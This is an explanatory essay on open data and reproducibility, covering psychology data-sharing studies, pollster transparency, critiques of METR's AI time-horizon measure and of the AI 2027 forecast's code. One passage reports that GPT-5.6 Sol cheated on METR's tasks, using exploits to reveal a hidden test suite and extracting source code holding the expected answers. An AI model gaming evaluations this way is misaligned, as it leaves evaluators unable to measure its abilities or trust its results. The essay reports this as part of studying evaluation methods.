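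The data were just as hard to get. The team needed the size of the original effect to decide how many animals to use, but the data were public for only 4 of the 193 experiments. After writing to the authors, the team still had no data for 131. Sometimes it estimated the numbers by measuring the heights of bars in a published graph. When a paper showed only a typical image, the team treated that image as the average and guessed how much the results varied.

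The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, and for 32% they gave no help or did not reply. The project produced reviewed plans for 87 experiments and finished 50. Besides missing detail, some authors would not share materials, and two-thirds of the reviewed protocols needed changes once laboratory work began. The project therefore could not check the 143 experiments it did not finish for errors.

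Much of the detail was missing for innocent reasons. One group of authors supplied mouse strains, raw data, injection procedures and an extra test that they had left out because the journal limited supplementary figures. Readers would have been wrong to hold those gaps against the paper, but they could not have distinguished it from one whose authors had something to hide.

Publishing data and code makes results easier to check. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) summarises SCORE, a programme that assessed 3,900 claims from the social and behavioural sciences and tested some of them. When the original data and code were available, repeating the published analysis usually gave the published result. But only about a third of the claims held up when independent analysts chose their own reasonable methods for the same data, and about half of the well-designed replications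 with new data succeeded. So an author who publishes data should expect critics to reach different answers fairly often, even if she made no mistake in her calculations. Sometimes the differences show that her result depended on one arbitrary choice, which readers need to know.

Sharing code does not always make results easy to reproduce. Meijer, Howard and colleagues (2025), in *Provide proactive reproducible analysis transparency with every publication*, cite research on papers that followed open-science practices. For between a quarter and nearly half of these papers, checkers could reproduce the results only after the authors explained more about their tools and workflow. Meijer and colleagues recommend recording each step automatically during the work instead of reconstructing the steps at publication. They have an interest in this recommendation because they built a platform that does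 this, but automatic recording would also make it harder to lose track of discarded analyses.

### Whether people with something to hide share less

If researchers with sound results share their data more readily, a refusal to share is a warning sign. *Willingness to Share Research Data* (Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, 2011) tested whether they do, using 49 psychology papers from 2004. Another project had already requested the data for these papers. Authors shared at least some data for 21 papers and none for 28, although all had signed a promise to share.

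Since nobody can check data that authors won't share, the researchers looked for signs of errors in the papers themselves. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which reflect the sample size) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. Readers can recalculate the p-value from the first two. For example, a paper might report F(1, 88) = 3.07 with p = .02 when the correct p-value is about .08, and so present a result as significant when it is not.

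The team recalculated 1,148 p-values and found 49 that didn't match the reported values, 36 of them in papers whose authors had not shared data. All seven papers that presented nonsignificant results as significant were also in this group. The evidence was weaker in the papers without shared data, where 16.7% of significant results had p-values just under the threshold, between .03 and .05, compared with 9.1% in the other papers.

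Later work did not support the finding about errors. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* (Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues, 2023) describes three large studies by Nuijten and colleagues in 2017 that found no convincing link between open data and these errors. Claesen's team reproduced the 2011 result from the same data, and 24 of the 32 reasonable versions of the main analysis they tried gave a significant result. They also applied the original method to 286 papers from 2012, for 108 of which the authors had shared data.

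In the newer sample, papers with shared data had 17% fewer errors, but the results were consistent with anything from 47% fewer to 31% more. Authors had shared data for 7 of the 21 papers (33%) that wrongly presented a result as significant, compared with 38% of the other 265. Knowing that a paper's data had been shared would therefore have raised a reader's confidence that it was free of such errors only from 92.7% to 93.5%. In the 2011 sample, it would have raised that confidence from 86% to 100%.

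The two samples came from different journals, and Claesen's team used software that finds only results in a standard format, although people checked the errors it flagged. Attitudes to sharing may also have changed between 2004 and 2012. Claesen and colleagues did not retest whether authors with weaker evidence share less, so that part of the 2011 study still rests on 49 papers. All these studies looked only at errors visible in the published text, so an author who mishandled her data but copied the results accurately would count as error-free.

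### Do open pollsters predict better?

Election polls allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare the final polls with the vote within days. Pollsters also differ in how much they disclose. Members of the Transparency Initiative of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) promise to publish details such as who paid for a poll and how they worded the questions, found respondents, and weighted the answers to match the population. FiveThirtyEight, an election-forecasting site, rated pollsters on both transparency and accuracy.

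Careful pollsters may be more willing to disclose their methods, so a link between openness and accuracy in pollster ratings would not show that openness improves polls. Readers could still use the link to decide which polls to believe, whatever its cause. But if this selection were the whole cause, a law requiring every pollster to join a transparency scheme would not improve the polls, and readers could no longer use membership to tell pollsters apart.

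A researcher could test whether openness itself helps by comparing each pollster's errors before and after it joined a transparency initiative with non-members' errors in the same elections. This would remove fixed differences between pollsters, although a firm might join in the same year that it hired better statisticians. The comparison should also cover polls that a firm ran and never released. A firm can disclose how it conducted its published polls without revealing that it shelved another because the result looked odd. To catch that, outsiders would need something like a trial register, with each poll entered before interviews begin.

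## METR's time-horizon measure and the critics who used its published data

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes enough for outsiders to recompute its best-known measurement, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours, and it usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person. Critics have had METR's paper since March 2025 and have also used its data and code, so the faults they found and METR's responses are now on record.

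### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) starts with 170 tasks that a computer can score. Sixty-six are single steps that take seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a METR collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. One, rated at 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, all rated at eight hours.

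METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR used researchers' estimates instead.

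METR leaves out failed attempts, and about half of the attempts on the longer tasks failed (272 of 558). Co-author David Rein said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that a failure suggests a harder task, but that using failures properly would take more people per task.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task of human length t:

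p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 raised to the power 1/0.6 is about 0.1, so the same model has a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and about 1.2 hours at 80%. If β were 1.2, success would fall more steeply as tasks got longer, and the 80% horizon would be 3.8 hours.

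METR plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### What METR released and what it kept

| Material | Released? | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The paper and its appendices | Yes | Compare METR's own engineers with its paid testers; see scores on less tidy tasks |
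| The paper describing HCAST | Yes | Learn how METR paid testers, what each task was about, and which tasks had solutions online |
| Each task's human time and family | Yes | Count the tasks at each length |
| Models' results on each task, and the analysis code | Yes | Repeat the analysis with fewer tasks or another curve |
| Task instructions and solutions | About 15% of tasks | Inspect that 15% for faults |
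| How much human times varied on each task | Not in the public HCAST release | Guess |

METR keeps most tasks private so that developers don't train models on them. Others have reused what it released. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates the horizons of models that answer without step-by-step reasoning, used the 11 of 78 HCAST task families that are public. METR had published one time per task with no range, so *Think Fast* assumed that the true time lay between 0.7 and 1.5 times the published one. That range is probably too narrow, because METR's later estimate of the noise implies that the true time falls within a factor of about 1.8 of the published one only 80% of the time, even when three people have timed the task.

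### Too few tasks in the range that mattered

In December 2025 a critic on LessWrong counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in METR's published task data. The best models' horizons had been in that range for most of the year, so solving one or two more tasks could noticeably raise a model's score. The critic added that the HCAST paper describes every task's topic. Many of the tasks in this range are cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which developers already train models to do, so a developer could raise its model's horizon unintentionally.

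METR's confidence intervals already showed that its estimates were rough. METR had put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The count showed one reason the interval was so wide. The argument about training was a more original criticism, because the intervals allow for an unlucky choice of tasks but not for models having trained on similar ones.

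On 22 January 2026 METR published a note on the measure's limitations by Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author. He agreed that the number of tasks, originally adequate, was "now becoming a problem" because the suite lacked tasks of two hours or more. A week later METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. But people had successfully timed only 5 of those 31, and the other lengths are estimates. The new suite also shortened the estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131, partly because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

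### Untidy tasks and slow humans

The harshest critic, Nathan Witkin, argued in *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will transform the economy. He took most of his evidence from METR's own papers.

METR scored its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel or the environment changed while the model worked. Witkin pointed out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Because METR described the messier tasks as closer to real work, he thought that finding should have been its main result.

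METR had already stated this caveat. Kwa and colleagues reported that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length, but that performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks. The 30% figure covers only models released by spring 2025 and depends on how long the tasks in the messier half are, so it would be a poor permanent summary. Witkin's complaint about presentation is stronger, because METR had advertised a measure of the "length of tasks AI agents can complete" without specifying which tasks and which humans it was based on. The paper was originally titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and METR has since added the word "Software".

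Witkin also argued that METR's human times are too long. In a small test on problems from METR's codebase, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If a typical tester takes five hours on a task that a specialist finishes in one, a "five-hour" horizon exaggerates how much of the specialist's work a model can replace.

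This objection also largely repeated what METR had published. The current version of the paper gives the 5-to-18-fold gap in its main text and adds that models' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, warns that its human times are probably overestimates and compares its testers to new hires or freelancers. The gap also partly reflects the maintainers' familiarity with the code.

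Witkin raised a new point about pay. Testers earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so a slower tester could earn more. He noted that the HCAST paper's section on problems with its human times does not mention this. The bonuses partly offset the incentive. A tester who succeeded received half the hourly rate times the average time on the task, and the fastest tester received a further full rate times that average. At an illustrative rate of $80 an hour, on a task that averages four hours, working an extra hour earns $80 but puts a $320 speed bonus at risk. A tester with a one-in-three chance of being fastest gives up about $107 on average by taking the extra hour, so she earns more by hurrying. A tester with a one-in-ten chance gives up only $32, so she earns more by working slowly. Some inflation of the human times is therefore plausible, but METR's published data can't show how much.

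Witkin left out another bias, which makes tasks look shorter. METR discards the attempt when someone gives up after six hours, even though it shows that the task takes that person more than six hours. Kwa acknowledged in a January note that counting such failures would raise the measured lengths. The human times are almost certainly too long for METR's own engineers, but it is unclear whether they are too long for contractors like the ones METR hired.

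### Tasks that models may have seen

To check which tasks were already online, Witkin then matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's analysis to the contamination ratings in the HCAST paper. Eleven of the 35 had public solutions, and ten more had public questions without public solutions. METR had published the ratings, but Witkin did the matching himself. The matching can't show how much the leaks raised models' scores. Measuring that would require re-running the analysis.

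The forum post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by a person who had written one of the tasks, used METR's data to reproduce its main result, a forecast that AI would do month-long tasks before 2030. The post then repeated the analysis with only the HCAST tasks marked as fully private, and the forecast date moved to mid-2039.

METR staff replied in the comments that he had removed more than he meant to. By keeping only HCAST tasks, he had dropped the 66 very short tasks that METR had written and kept private. Without them, models older than GPT-4 fail every task and have no measurable horizon, so the trend rests on two years of data instead of six. One METR author calculated that using 32 tasks instead of 170 makes the error bars about 2.3 times as wide (the square root of 170/32), and that using a third of the time span makes them another 3 times as wide,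 or 6.9 times in total.

When the contributor restored the short tasks, the date moved to mid-2030, about half a year later than in his version of the full analysis. He corrected the post and wrote that he should have shown METR his calculations first. Readers who saw only the first version would have believed that METR's forecast depended on leaked tasks. Because the data was public, the contributor could make the mistaken claim and METR could trace it to a single filtering choice.

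He also distrusted METR's estimated task times, partly because he had been paid more when the tester he recruited for his own task reported more hours. METR's data listed the easy version of that task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. To his surprise, removing every task with an estimated time barely changed the trend. He suspected that models almost never solved those tasks, so errors in their lengths had little effect yet. The result will be less reassuring as models improve and solve more of them.

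### Whether the trend survives

Defenders of the graph often reply that errors in the human times don't matter much if they affect every task equally. If every task took a tenth as long, every horizon would shrink by the same factor, and the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin answered that the errors are probably not equal. A specialist may save a small share of the time on a one-minute task and a large share on an eight-hour one, so correcting the times would shorten long horizons more than short ones and slow the measured growth.

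The gap between contractors and maintainers can explain only part of the growth in METR's figures. The time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a 3,300-fold increase, or about 11.7 doublings. If the entire 18-fold gap applied at the top of the scale and none of it at the bottom, the increase would still be about 180-fold, or 7.5 doublings. The doubling time would rise from about 7 months to about 11, which is a large change for a forecast.

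This calculation covers only errors in timing. It is less informative about the faster growth since 2024, because the newest models' horizons depend on the longest tasks. Most of the long tasks lack measured human times, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague whom Kwa cites in the January note, had raised the same concern.

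Another critique, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, redefined the horizon as the task length at which a model's success rate falls to that of the human testers. Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly caught up with METR's testers, which produced the absurd figure in the title. If better-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the model's horizon would fall to 35.9 minutes, but the projected date of human-level performance would move only from early to late 2026.

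Readers of Witkin's article in Transformer also raised the trend. One argued that the graph clearly contains some signal and that critics should make testable predictions about how far it will generalise. Witkin accepted that AI is getting better at software engineering but replied that, beyond this, "the proper update is zero". The reader also cited METR's follow-up study, which found similar exponential growth in other fields. Witkin did not accept this as independent support, because many of the study's task times were annotators' guesses and AI companies train heavily for its benchmarks.

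He is right that benchmarks with the same faults can agree for the wrong reason. But not updating at all would make sense only if the errors were large enough to hide most of a 3,300-fold increase, and he did not show any that large. Timing specialists on a sample of the long tasks would be a useful next step. He said he would consider writing up predictions but did not promise to.

METR had not commented on Witkin's arguments when Transformer published them. This does not imply that METR conceded them, since its staff had answered other critics at length in public, and Witkin acknowledged those replies.

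### METR's own corrections

Kwa's January note went further than most of the critics in places. He wrote that he had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software. He also admitted that METR had done the least work it could to get a sufficiently robust result, because making and timing tasks was expensive. But he stood by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and its extrapolation to month-long tasks around 2030.

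On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. A standard fit picks the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. METR's code had also subtracted a penalty proportional to β squared. Statisticians use this technique, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it made every curve too shallow.

The effect was largest for the best models, which pass most tasks in the suite. Their curves fall to 50% only near the longest tasks, so the data barely constrain where that happens, and a flatter curve gets there later. If a model's 80% horizon is 1.2 hours, its 50% horizon is about 12 hours with a slope of 0.6 and just under 9 hours with a slope of 0.7. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

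METR does not identify who found the mistake, either in its update log or in the note explaining the correction. An outsider may have reported it, or a METR statistician may have found it while trying other methods, so the correction isn't evidence that open code helps critics find errors. The 2025 paper reported that changing the regularisation setting made little difference to the trend. That seems to have been true, and it still is. Poleg's *Old/New* takes doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023 from METR's results file, close to the January figures of 196 and 131, although METR has added models since then. But checking the trend did not rule out errors in the horizons of individual models once they approached the end of the suite.

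The note then tested other defensible choices, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, the model closest to that limit.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | About 9 h |
| Other reasonable curves | As low as about 8 h |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
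| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The second row shows a flaw in the method, since better performance on short tasks gives a shorter 50% horizon. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail an easy task, so a few careless failures make the fitted curve shallower, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours.

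Witkin had noticed that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact, although different testers would have produced different times. The noise adjustment addresses this. METR estimated that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates made without a successful timing are within a factor of 4. With errors this large, the tasks rated longest are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the best models' horizons. To estimate by how much, METR added noise to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The method is fragile, because the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

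When METR left out public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Nearly all of the difference came from the RE-Bench tasks, which Opus 4.6 solved far more often than Opus 4.5. Contamination could explain this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public task, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench. METR concluded that a small number of tasks can change a horizon substantially. Outsiders had already raised concerns about the small number of tasks and the use of public ones, but it was METR that measured the effect on its leading model.

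### A finding that needed the raw results

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) went beyond the caveats METR had already stated, using its public results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's method assumes a straight-line relationship, in which every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve shared by all the models, which better predicted results held out from the fitting.

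The new curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is not much harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump. A METR author had said something similar in his reply to the HCAST contributor, that with private tasks alone it was hard to tell whether longer tasks under an hour were harder at all.

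Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth in time horizons, and they note that release dates are not used to fit the horizons. They take the human task times as given, so their result can't settle Witkin's complaint about those times.

### Three numbers for one model

METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual software. In one task the model packaged exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

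Suppose that a model makes ten attempts at a long task, succeeds without cheating in three, cheats in four and fails in three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating. The task is therefore beyond the model's 50% time horizon under the first rule, within it under the second, and exactly at it under the third.

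| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of the three figures robust. If it had published only the standard one, Sol would have looked about level with Claude Opus 4.6, and few readers would have guessed that another rule gave a result more than 20 times as large. Publishing all three showed readers that the test could no longer measure the model's ability reliably. METR instead used the long-run trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

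METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. It said their review had not changed its conclusions or tone, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. A critic could use this to question METR's independence, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

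### How the measure's standing changed

No survey has measured how much people trust time horizons, but how they use the measure gives some indication. Nguyen and Fithian, writing after most of the critiques, quote the *New York Times* calling METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" and credit the chart with helping to build support for slowing AI development. Transformer had published Witkin's demand to abandon the graph, but it still covered the Sol result in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* and explained METR's method without dismissing it.

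People who use METR's data have adopted some of its warnings. *The Customer Is the Builder* (October 2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the trend to month-long and year-long tasks. But it explains that a horizon is not how long an agent can work unattended, leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, and calls its dates an extrapolation rather than a forecast. The 16-hour limit comes from METR, which added a notice on 8 May 2026 that measurements beyond it are unreliable.

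The measure has lost usefulness more because models can now complete nearly all of its tasks than because critics discredited it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) told supporters that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a 2026 forum post, argued that the intervals had become too wide to separate models that clearly differ in ability, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overlapping intervals exaggerate the problem, because an easy set of tasks would raise both models' horizons together, so comparisons between models are more precise than either estimate. But that doesn't help with models that pass nearly every task. The last model METR added to its public chart was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026, along with the 16-hour notice.

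## The AI 2027 timelines forecast and its published code

METR measures what AI models can do now, and others have extended its trend to estimate when AI will do far more. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025) is a month-by-month story in which a leading American company automates programming in early 2027 and within about a year has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In the ending that its authors thought more likely, AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo led the work with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

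The group published five supplements with the story, on timelines, takeoff (how fast AI would go from automated programming to superintelligence), computing power, AI goals and security. It also released the simulation code for timelines and takeoff on GitHub, in uvafan's *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*. The instructions are a few lines long, and users enter their own parameters in a file and run one script for each method.

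In an interview for AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged that vague statements are more likely to be true, but said it is still valuable to work out a specific future, even an unlikely one. He thought the AI 2027 story should probably have included more strange events, although each one would have given critics more to attack.

### Two models and a number without a method

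Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder". By their definition, a company has one when it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 AI agents for every human research engineer, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. They used two models:

- **Time-horizon model.** This extends METR's trend until the 80% horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder, then adds a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap.
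- **Benchmarks and gaps.** This starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems that METR also uses. It then adds time for each ability that RE-Bench doesn't test, such as working in a very large codebase.

Both models draw parameter values at random from ranges that each forecaster chose, and repeat this many times to get a spread of dates. Three forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave their own estimates for the second model.

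| Median date for a superhuman coder (April 2025) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 | 2027 | Not given |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All things considered | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The bottom row gives each forecaster's opinion after allowing for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. It has no published equation, parameters or code. FutureSearch later explained some of its thinking in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, which argued that forecasting inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. But readers can't see which factors moved Lifland's forecast from 2027 to 2030, or how much each one contributed.

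In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who later explained the error in the LEAP survey, published a critique of the timelines supplement that was almost as long as the supplement. He worked through the team's code, which ran to about 300 lines. He did not discuss the all-things-considered forecast, because the team had given no further information about it. His critique therefore did not cover the forecast the team believed, which they had reached by adjusting the numbers he criticized.

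### A horizon that becomes infinite on a fixed date

The time-horizon model starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland assigned a 45% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes 4.5 months, and 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Jurkovic assigned them 50% and 40%, and both forecasters left 10% for growth that slows down.

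In the superexponential case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The total time for n doublings is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. titotal pointed out that neither the starting horizon nor the threshold for a superhuman coder affects that date.

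Jurkovic set the threshold at a horizon of 1.5 months of work, while Lifland set it at 10 years to allow for the tidiness of METR's tasks. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach those thresholds, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year and excluding any help that AI gives to AI research.

| Growth in the time horizon | Months to reach 1.5 months of work | Months to reach 10 years of work |
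|---|---|---|
| Exponential, from 15 minutes | 45 | 73 |
| Superexponential, from 15 minutes | 29 | 37 |
| Superexponential, from 15 nanoseconds | 45 | 45 |

On the superexponential curve, making the threshold 80 times as long delays the superhuman coder by only eight months, and making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays it by at most 16 months. A Reddit user had already tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds in the published simulation. The most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035 because the exponential runs took much longer.

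The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, written in late 2025, argued that when he lowered the starting horizon, he should also have lengthened the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should take much longer to double its horizon. By that rule, an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't address the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, which also determines the forecast date. The horizon becomes infinite after 90 months at 5% and after 30 months at 15%. The April model used 10% in every superexponential run, though Lifland added uncertainty in an update.

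Lifland's main argument for superexponential growth is that the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point if an AI will ever be able to do anything people can do, however long it takes them. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so such an AI would have an infinite horizon, as METR's researchers had said. He also thinks that long projects depend on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can manage a one-year project has most of what it needs for a two-year one.

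Neither argument shows that the faster growth has already begun, or how fast it is. Lifland later estimated the difficulty of various doublings before working out what shrinkage his estimates implied. He got about 7% per doubling when he compared jumps of a few hours with jumps of a few weeks, and 30% when he compared weeks with years. He concluded that the formula was probably too aggressive for short tasks and too cautious for long ones.

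titotal asked what could cause the growth at the far end of the curve. Near the end of the 45 months, the horizon goes from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, which is too short a time for much new computing power or data to arrive. Nor can AI-assisted research explain it, because the model counts that separately. Jurkovic's threshold is low enough that most of his runs stop long before this point. But Lifland's range of possible thresholds ran up to 1,200 years, so some of his runs reached it.

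titotal fitted two different curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters, that looked nearly identical by eye. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with some argument behind it, whose dates for a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never. The AI Futures Project agreed with this section, replying that it would have suited the project's own blog.

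titotal thought that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little support. Lifland answered that they have to rely on some guess. Someone deciding whether to go to law school must act as if AI will or won't upend the profession before the degree pays off, and he thought a flawed model plus intuition was a better guide than intuition alone. This is a reasonable argument for building the model, but a weaker one for presenting its output in detailed graphs, since readers may not realise how much the predicted date depends on the forecasters' intuition.

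### The interpolation bug

The simulation assumed that AI would speed up AI research as it improved. It represented this with a progress multiplier, the ratio of the pace of algorithmic progress to the pace researchers would manage without AI. Lifland put the multiplier at 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives, and the code had to fill in the values between.

Let x be the share of the way to a superhuman coder, from 0 to 1. The published code used:

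multiplier = 1.1^(1−x) × 8.5^x

Halfway there, this gives the square root of 1.1 × 8.5, or 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply the same method to the part of the multiplier above 1, which is the speed-up that AI adds:

multiplier = 1 + 0.1^(1−x) × 7.5^x

At the halfway point, this gives 1 plus the square root of 0.75, or 1.87. The model then averages the multiplier with 1 because it assumes that AI doesn't speed up the growth of computing power. Overall AI progress at that point ran at about twice its normal pace, but Lifland had intended about 1.4 times.

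titotal exposed the problem by running the model backwards in time, which forecasters call a backcast. With the published formula, the multiplier falls below 1 in the past, and he got about 0.6 for 2022. That would mean that researchers in 2022 worked much more slowly than they would have without any AI. It also contradicted the supplement itself, in which Jurkovic guessed that AI assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster in 2022–2024. The intended formula can't go below 1.

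At the time, titotal considered the equation bad and unjustified rather than a bug. One reader of his critique suggested treating human-driven progress as constant and letting only the AI-driven part grow, which is close to what Lifland had intended. The AI Futures Project admitted that its write-up had not been precise enough to show that intention. Its best evidence of that intention was that the code stored the multipliers with 1 already subtracted, which would have been an odd choice otherwise. A critic with only the write-up could not have found the mistake, and nothing in the code alone showed that the formula was wrong. The problem appeared only when titotal compared the code's output with what the forecasters said they believed.

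Fixing the bug alone moved the model's median nine months later. It also improved the superexponential curve's fit to METR's older results, though the project attributed much of that improvement to luck because it had not tested the fit before publishing. Lifland took responsibility, and the project conceded that it would have found the bug if it had run that test.

titotal made mistakes too. When the project repeated his backcast of the time horizon, the exponential curve fitted the past substantially better than in his version, and it suspected an error on his side.

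### What the graphs and the write-up left out

A note on the AI 2027 website showed METR's results with a rising curve drawn through them. titotal found that the graph left out METR's two oldest points, for GPT-2 and GPT-3. The team told him that such short time horizons were not meaningful, but the graph included GPT-3.5 at 8 seconds and left out GPT-3 at 2 seconds. He thought the curve looked worse with the missing points restored. The graph also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of METR's 15, an error the team later fixed.

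The simulation did not produce the curve either. The curve's caption described doublings that got 15% easier, compared with 10% in the model. Lifland confirmed that he had drawn a simplified version to give a rough sense of the story's trajectory. He had planned to replace it with a real run of the model but ran out of time. Months later, the team found that even the simplified curve was wrong, because its code shortened each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon by 15% instead of each doubling of the horizon itself.

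This mattered because people used the curve to test the forecast. When OpenAI's new models fell on it in spring 2025, Alexander wrote that the result seemed to support one of the team's predictions. Kokotajlo called the data consistent with superexponential growth, but added that it was far too early to tell. The AI Futures Project apologised for not using a real run. It also argued that the mistake had understated its case, because the drawn curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's typical run, so the new models would have beaten a correct graph. The project is probably right about the direction of the error. But readers who saw the points land on the curve thought the model had predicted them correctly, when the curve did not come from a run of the model.

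The RE-Bench part of the second model had a similar gap. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, and it reached their target of 1.5 in 2026. titotal checked the code and found that the simulation didn't use this calculation. Instead, it used date ranges that the forecasters had typed in, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

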